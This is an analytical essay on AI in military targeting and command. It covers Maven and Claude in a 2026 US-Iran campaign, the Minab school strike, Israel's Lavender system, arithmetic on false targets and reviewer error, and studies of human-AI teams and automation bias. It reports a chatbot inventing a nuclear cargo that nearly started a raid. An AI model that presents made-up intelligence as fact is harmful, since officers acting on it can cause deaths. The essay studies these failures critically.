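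Developers can run a game-playing program through millions of games and count its wins. An army would find it much harder to tell a brilliant plan that nobody understands from a bad one. Suppose it let an AI command ten battles and the AI won seven. A commander with an even chance in each battle would win at least seven about 17% of the time, so the result would prove little. Small actions, such as drone attacks, happen often enough to allow a reliable comparison, so an army could establish that AI commands them better than people do long before it could establish the same for a campaign.

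An AI that commands better than people may also gain less from it than one would expect. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers an AI that makes faster and smarter decisions than people, and argues that even a perfect opponent will often lose because a sensible enemy acts unpredictably. In rock, paper, scissors, nobody can do better than chance against someone who chooses at random. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended in disaster. Weisiger thinks an AI might find the best gamble but couldn't make it safe, and that it couldn't break through a well-prepared defence without losses, however good its plan.

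This limits how much an army would gain from an AI commander, but it doesn't show that a human commander would do as well. A slightly better poker player still has bad luck, but wins a lot of money over thousands of hands. A small advantage would add up in the same way over a long war with thousands of small engagements, provided the army could replace its losses.

### Chinese views

Chinese writers disagree about this as well. In 2016, soon after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, Chen Hanghui of the army's command college wrote in the Chinese military press about a coming time when people could no longer think fast enough to keep up with combat. The PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, has since published more cautious views, in which people make the plans and AI helps carry them out.

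In July 2026, Chen Feng responded on Guancha, a Chinese news and commentary website, to Elon Musk's prediction that AI will surpass humanity's combined intelligence in about five years. Chen Feng thinks AI is excellent at laborious staff work and at offering optimised plans, and accepts that an AI commander could beat a weak enemy. But Chen Feng argues that AI can only help against a strong enemy, not take over, because its training data set an upper limit on what it can do, whereas people keep inventing new responses. AI's mathematical discoveries are evidence against such a limit, but they don't show that AI can adapt to a live enemy.

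Chen Feng also argues that AI cannot exceed human intelligence because people are the judges in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. But a judge doesn't have to be better than the contestants, just as a referee can see who won a chess game without being able to beat either player. Chen Feng argues more persuasively that law and morality are often too ambiguous to write down as fixed limits for a machine, and concludes that people must make the final decisions.

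In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of the Chinese military's National Defence University had built an AI commander to lead forces in simulated wars, because senior officers had little time to take part. They gave it the personality of a steady, experienced commander and limited its memory so that it would forget things, as people do. It has no authority over real troops because the Communist Party insists on its own command of the armed forces, a reason that would still apply however well the program performed in simulations.

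## What do human reviewers add when AI proposes the targets?

Armed forces that use AI in war say that people approve every strike, but AI now helps draw up the lists of targets. A reviewer who accepts every target the software proposes adds little beyond formal approval, but one who has information the software lacks may keep a school off the list.

### From sensor to strike

A strike usually takes six steps: identifying a possible target, locating it precisely, checking that it is valid and lawful, ranking it against other targets, assigning a unit and weapon to it, and firing. According to Air Force Times, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It therefore speeds up identifying, locating, ranking and assigning. Lawyers and commanders still check and approve targets,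 although Maven reportedly does some of the legal assessment.

AI accounts for only part of the time saved. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that even the best image recognition is useless to analysts who have to work with PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens. Putting everything on one screen would save time even without image recognition.

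### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The clearest claim that military AI can replace people in large numbers is based on Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) compared the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises, with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps matched the cell's efficiency with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US history, which makes it a demanding benchmark.

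However, an exercise is easier than a war, and sensors and networks improved a great deal between 2003 and the exercises, with or without AI. The 20 people also relied on others who collected the intelligence, maintained the databases and wrote the software. The comparison covers only the two groups' speed, not their accuracy.

A targeting officer in the corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he estimated he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which would cut the time for each decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. That makes his own work less than three times as fast, so most of the hundredfold saving must have come from elsewhere, such as gathering information and passing it between offices.

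Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven, has made a bolder claim. According to Rudaw, he said that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That would cut the labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300. His figure of 50 to 100 analysts suggests that he was counting different work from Probasco.

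Even if a targeting cell can shrink this much, the armed forces may not need fewer people overall. Stanley told Congress that the number of Maven users had quadrupled to more than 50,000.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The Arms Control Association reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

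Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites the Washington Post's sources, who said that Maven, together with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says Claude flags points of interest for intelligence staff but doesn't explicitly create targets. Both accounts could be true, because Claude is only one part of Maven.

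*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades before the war, with thousands of people gathering intelligence and studying satellite photographs. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets, so many of the first day's thousand targets probably came from the existing list, and AI may have mainly helped to organise the attack on them.

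Finding targets also doesn't seem to have limited the campaign. Rudaw cites a report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models. After three weeks, US forces were striking 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures quoted in Al-Monitor (2026). If both numbers are right, a faster Maven would have added little, because aircraft, munitions or human approval limited the number of strikes.

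Outsiders can't easily check how much people reviewed. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress didn't have enough detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. The US military may not record which strikes used AI, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without such records, nobody can compare the error rate of targets AI suggested with that of targets people found.

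### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed about 150 to 175 people, depending on the count. Most of the dead were children.

The evidence about the building is strong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports that the building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt. Video shows a US-made Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring base on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

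The explanation for the strike is less certain, because it comes from news reports about an unpublished inquiry. According to these reports, a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly turned this data into coordinates without checking it against recent images. But the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau writes in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that people did validate the strike with satellite imagery. The full inquiry should settle this, but the Pentagon had not released it by 22 September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. By then Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, although the military hadn't officially accepted responsibility.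 Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reports that President Trump said in June he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was to blame.

Another allegation is that a US intelligence analyst had recorded the change years before the war. Shafirko (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, a Russian state media summary of a Bloomberg report, says the analyst used a software tool with no link to the official targeting database. If that is true, a person had made the right judgement, but it never reached the commanders.

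Nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Officials have told reporters that an AI error is unlikely, and Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the New York Times reported that the strike didn't necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Just Security leaves open the possibility that Maven repeated the old label and made it look more reliable than it was. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify a failure it didn't create.

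A similar failure happened in 1999, long before Maven, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map.

The reviewers at Minab lacked current information, or didn't look for it. Time pressure doesn't explain the failure, since the building had been a school for about ten years. Just Security points out that a lawyer reviewing the target with the same old data would not have found the error. An internet search might have, because the school had its own website. Software that compares old and new satellite images might also have found it, but Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally request that comparison only after noticing something odd.

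The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command also uses more public information and has strengthened its checks on planned targets. Here people and AI review each other's work. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so a person still has to act on what it flags.

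Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The reported facts of Minab support part of that warning, even if AI played no role. Several people could have approved the target, but the extra approvals would have added nothing if they relied on the same wrong label.

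### Twenty seconds for each name

Review time is most disputed in Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to the enemy and recommends them to analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021.

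A second system, Lavender, rates people rather than buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants, and that the military began relying on it after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". Reviewers mainly checked whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had few women in their military wings.

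The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider has been able to time the reviews. Both accounts could be partly accurate, since the rules may require an independent examination that officers skip under pressure.

Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours, which one person could finish in a few weeks. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 men who weren't militants, and checking that they were men could not remove any of them. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people with the same name as a militant. To catch these mistakes, a reviewer would need to know what the man did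 or who was using his phone.

Some of the deaths in Gaza had little to do with mistaken identity. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, their superiors allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military denies this. People would have set such a limit, so it would have applied even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly.

### Removing the false targets

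Even accurate software can give reviewers a list of mostly false targets when harmless objects far outnumber real targets. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are real targets. It correctly flags 90% of the real targets (900) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000 objects (990). More than half of the 1,890 objects on its list are therefore harmless.

The detector still makes reviewers far more productive. At ten minutes each, checking all 100,000 objects would take nearly 16,700 hours. Checking only the detector's list would take 315 hours, but reviewers would never see the 100 real targets it missed.

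But reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose each reviewer approves 95% of the real targets and 10% of the false ones, and a second reviewer checks everything the first approves. If their mistakes are unrelated, the list shrinks as follows:

| Stage | Real targets | False targets | Share of the list that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| After one reviewer | 855 | 99 | 10% |
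| After two reviewers | 812 | 10 | 1.2% |

The second reviewer helps this much only if they have different information from the first, such as a newer photograph, an intercepted call or a school's website. If both look at the same outdated record, the second will tend to approve the same 99 false targets. The first reviewer likewise needs different information from the detector. People who see only the image and label the software produced will find it hard to reject even 90% of its mistakes, and may also trust it too much.

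Good checks take time. One person spending 20 seconds on each object could go through the detector's list in ten and a half hours. If every check took half an hour, the two rounds of review would take about 1,420 hours, which would occupy nearly 120 people for a twelve-hour shift. A cell of 20 people would have only about five minutes per check to finish in one shift. An armed force that uses AI to cut its targeting staff by 99% may therefore have to rehire some of them as reviewers, accept a slower pace or strike more false targets.

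The share of false targets on the detector's list rises as a campaign destroys real ones. If only 100 real targets remain among the 100,000 objects, the same detector flags 90 real and 999 false ones, so 92% of its list is false. A record of objects that reviewers have already rejected would help, as long as someone updates it when an empty warehouse becomes a rocket store.

### A cargo that didn't exist

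Language models can also introduce a different kind of error by making up intelligence. *US Military Nearly Started World War III After AI Chatbot Hallucinated* (Wilkins, 2026) relays CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and officers prepared to seize the ship. US aircraft were in the air and armed troops were getting ready to board when the error came to light, and the military called off the raid. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war" with China.

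Whoever caught the mistake did so very late. The analyst was the first human reviewer and was best placed to stop it, knowing that the claim came from a chatbot. Officers who saw only the finished report had less reason to doubt it, because it looked like the reports they normally relied on. To catch the error, a reviewer had to ask what evidence there was for the cargo, such as a photograph, an intercepted message or a witness. A rule that every claim in a report must link to its original source would make that question easier to ask. The rule would not have prevented the strike at Minab, where the label had an official source but was out of date.

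### Did faster targeting win anything?

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), John Arquilla, a long-time US defence analyst, argues that AI-aided air power failed against Iran and blames an obsession with speed for many of the campaign's mistakes. In the weeks after Minab, air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals. Arquilla calculates that at around 500 targets a day, each target received just under three minutes of thought. The US military's goal of 1,000 targets an hour would leave less than four seconds for each.

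This arithmetic assumes that reviewers consider one target at a time. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each target could get nearly an hour. Analysts had also studied many of the fixed targets years before. Arquilla doesn't compare the number of schools and hospitals hit with the number in slower campaigns, so the figures don't show how much of the harm came from speed. His calculation is still a fair warning about the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give even 20 people working in parallel only 72 seconds for each one.

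Stanley had told Congress the opposite in May: "The question now is not whether it works". As evidence, Stanley cited the 13,000 targets and a cut in the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. These figures measure activity rather than success, much as the count of enemy dead did in Vietnam. The Washington Post's sources said the faster pace also reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which is a more relevant benefit. Iran could still strike back, though, as Stanley also reported that Iranian drones and missiles attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

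A defender of Maven could reply that Arquilla is criticising strategic bombing, which he thinks had failed before anyone used AI for it. On that view, the strategy was at fault rather than the AI, because a campaign can hit its targets and still not make a government give in. Nobody can tell from the war what would have happened without Maven, and a slower campaign might have achieved even less. But Arquilla's case still counts against the idea that faster targeting can make up for a poor strategy. Campaigns also tend to strike the most important targets first, so each additional day of strikes is likely to gain less, while the share of false targets may rise.

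Reviewers can also ask whether hitting a real target is worthwhile. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike on an enemy commander might still alienate a country whose help is needed to end the war. A reviewer with 45 seconds has little chance to weigh such consequences.

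The value of speed depends on the target. Fecteau recalls that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before US forces could hit them. Against such launchers, saving ten minutes may make a strike possible. A building that has stood for decades will usually still be there the next day, so a commander often has time to have someone check what it is now.

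## Do people and AI decide better together than either alone?

Having someone check a machine's answers helps only if that person fixes more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers therefore compare a team with whichever member does better alone. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 85%, and the two together 80%. The AI has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get more correct diagnoses from the AI alone. By this measure, the doctor and AI are complementary only if together they beat 85%. Economists use the term differently, to mean that better machines make human skill more valuable.

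### Results from hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 comparisons in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but where the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people received advice from AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the teams 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the teams 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues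 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older software, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, and in those the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. But the pattern is the same as in the earlier experiments, and almost all of the studies are different.

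A stronger model leaves people fewer mistakes to catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put difficult questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. A rule that used each side's confidence to choose between the two answers was right on only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, which made those questions hard to identify. Specialists would probably have caught more of its mistakes than members of the public did.

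*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either. In a second dataset, people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and couldn't reply to it. They did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks and AI, so conversation may not explain the whole difference in results. If conversation does matter, a targeting screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" is a poor design.

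Medical studies also disagree. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than AI alone. A likely reason is that the first study combined separate diagnoses, so one side's mistake could cancel the other's, whereas a doctor who has seen the AI's answer may adopt its mistake.

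### How a supervisor can make a good machine worse

Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 radar contacts and gets 90% of them right. Its supervisor corrects 40% of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 6% of its 900 correct answers. This fixes 40 answers and spoils 54, so the team is right 88.6% of the time, less often than the machine alone.

Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overrides. The team's accuracy is

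a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

This is greater than a only if the corrected errors, (1 − a)c, outnumber the spoiled answers, aw. The supervisor therefore improves on the machine only if

w < c(1 − a)/a.

If the supervisor always corrects 40% of errors, the limit on wrong overrides shrinks quickly as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the supervisor corrects | Correct answers the supervisor can override before the team does worse |
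|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

The condition depends on whether the supervisor tends to be right when overruling the machine, not on the supervisor's accuracy when working alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this result and apply it to seven studies of doctors. Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in only three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the team did worse than the AI.

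In one of the three successes, specialists examined video of growths in the bowel. They were right in 42% of the cases the AI got wrong and wrong in 5.5% of the cases it got right, almost the same rates as the supervisor in the example. But their AI was right only 73% of the time, which left them many errors to correct, and the team reached 80%. At the same rates, with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the team would have been right about 89% of the time.

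Campagner and colleagues suspect that a strong AI also discourages doctors from correcting it, which may be true but doesn't explain every failure. In a study of knee scans, radiologists ended up right in 203 of the 306 cases the AI got wrong, a much better rate than the bowel specialists managed. The team still did worse than the AI alone, because the radiologists ended up wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases the AI got right.

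The condition also counts all mistakes equally, though they rarely do equal harm in war. Correctly vetoing a strike may save a school, while wrongly vetoing a strike on a warehouse may only delay it by a day. If an uncorrected error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit becomes kc(1 − a)/a. With k = 10, the reviewer of a machine that is 99% accurate can override about 4% of its correct answers and still reduce the total harm. So a reviewer can be worth having even if the target list becomes less accurate overall. On a ship under missile attack, a wrong override does more harm than an uncorrected error, because one wrong veto could sink the ship.

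Some tasks are done best when people don't intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

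### Trusting AI too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. In the formula, automation bias lowers c and algorithm aversion raises w.

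Lie detection is an example of aversion. People are little better than chance at spotting lies. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), some participants received advice from a simulated AI that was right 89% of the time. The more confident the AI was, the further people departed from its judgement, especially when it called a statement a lie. Human involvement either worsened the AI's performance or had no effect. Participants tended to overestimate their own ability, and may also have been reluctant to accuse anyone of lying.

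How much people know about AI seems to affect how they use it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. The advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. If learning about AI causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on it more, and only further training would make them more cautious.

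### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

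| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, in easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, in easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to civilians. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst.

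The figures for wrong and right advice are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also estimated how often people followed the AI's advice in only the rounds where it was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they put this at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are weak evidence that both groups were averse to AI, or that they were equally averse. The number of rounds counted suggests that the figures include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so the participant had nothing to change.

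The cadets' better results when given wrong advice may also have little to do with their attitude to AI. The civilians' practice score of 52% is about what they would have scored by guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores uses only five rounds per person, so it can't fully remove this difference. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time chatbots had become common. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

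Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but say they can't prove it. The experiment also doesn't show whether cadets would improve on a good AI, because the advice they received was wrong half the time. A real targeting tool that performed that badly would be useless, and a cadet who had used a reliable one for months might check its advice less carefully.

### Patriot and Vincennes

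During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. A Patriot battery then shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that these three cases made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

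The Patriot crews were fairly inexperienced and relied too much on the system's automated outputs. John Hawley, an Army psychologist quoted in Breaking Defense, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. But better training might not have been enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little information with which to overrule the system.

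The missiles that the Patriot was meant to detect were also rare. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of the war saw nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the Patriot had mistaken even one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, most of its alarms would have been false.

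In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, like an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of people rejecting a correct output, and say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The official investigation, as Ding summarises it, supports the narrower claim that Aegis supplied accurate data and the crew misreported it.

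The crew may have misread the data rather than distrusted it. The Aegis display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for displaying that rate while Aegis was in development, but he was overruled. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. An operator who looked up the old number would then have seen the Navy aircraft's descent instead of the airliner's data.

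Telling crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. Crews need to know which readings are reliable. The Aegis altitude data on the Vincennes were reliable, but the Patriot's system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had already performed badly in exercises. Knowing this would have given the Patriot crew reason to doubt their system and the Vincennes crew reason to check the altitude again.

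### Losing the skill to check

Supervisors can get worse at catching errors because the machine does most of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation gives operators less practice but still requires them to take over in the most difficult situations. If lack of practice cuts the share of errors a supervisor corrects from 40% to 20%, the share of correct decisions they can wrongly override before the pair does worse than the machine alone also halves. For a machine that is right 90% of the time, that limit falls from 4.4% to 2.2%.

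There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can weaken people's own skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found them in 22.4%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

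Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. These skills are closer to the ones a supervisor of AI needs.

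Rare errors are also harder to notice, even for someone who hasn't lost any skill. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of luggage for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. A supervisor may therefore correct a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, in which case the 0.4% limit for a 99% accurate machine is too high.

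### Training and design that can help

In Wolfe's later experiments, people missed fewer objects after short bursts of practice in which the objects appeared often and they received feedback on each answer. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. An armed force could slip known errors into the lists its reviewers check and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. It could also take the AI away for part of an exercise to test whether the reviewers' skills had declined.

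Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer can also help. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when a design made them stop and think, for example by deciding first or waiting for the advice, than when it gave them explanations, but they liked these designs less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends making people give a reason for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. But deciding first isn't enough by itself. Doctors decided first in all seven of Campagner's studies, and in four of the studies the team still did worse than the AI.

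Dividing the work may be more effective than having one member check the other. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task performed better relative to their stronger member. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this using questions on which their model had low confidence. They broke each question into parts and gave people the parts that were hardest for the model. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long documents, but made no difference to their ability to detect deception, perhaps because the signs of a lie are spread across a conversation. Dividing the work might also fail to help people detect an enemy's feint, if each report looks normal and only the combination is suspicious.

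Armed forces could also choose supervisors for how well they work with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone didn't always do best with AI. Those who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. An air force that picks its best image analysts to supervise target recognition software may therefore overlook some of the people who would do it best, unless it also tests candidates with the software.

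## Which decisions should people keep, and what work does that leave them?

Some people want humans to decide whom a weapon kills because they think humans decide better, which tests can confirm or refute. Others think a person ought to decide even if people make more mistakes. Accuracy tests can't settle whether they are right, but if they are, a human supervisor may be worth having even when that supervisor makes a good machine less accurate.

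Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Beyond Belief* that people confuse "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". They want AI to compete against human experts in complex, uncertain simulated battles. In their view, the sceptics would be proved right only if serious attempts to build such AI kept failing, probably for decades.

Hill and Gerras themselves sometimes mix facts with wishes. They say AI will inevitably outperform human commanders, though nobody has yet run the tests they propose. They also say moral concerns shouldn't limit its development, partly because they have rarely stopped armies from acquiring terrible weapons. That is a prediction about what states will do, and it doesn't show that the concerns are mistaken. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US military teaching centre in Hawaii, also describes much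 of the ethical anxiety as misplaced. But it warns that fear of falling behind could lead forces to field systems before understanding their limits.

### Is a human decision worth extra deaths?

The main argument against requiring human decisions is that a more accurate autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians. Suppose crews who approve every shot kill ten civilians in 100 strikes, and an autonomous weapon would kill six. Keeping the crews would then mean four more civilian deaths per 100 strikes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers, partly because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves.

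Commanders may respond to a better weapon by using it more. If they order twice as many strikes, the autonomous weapon kills 12 civilians, compared with the ten that crews would kill in the original number of strikes. If they would order the same strikes either way, the autonomous weapon kills six, and anyone who wants to keep the crews has to explain what justifies the four additional deaths.

One answer comes from the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A machine might estimate better than an officer how many people are in a building, but deciding how many deaths would be excessive is a judgement about values. The law places that duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack.

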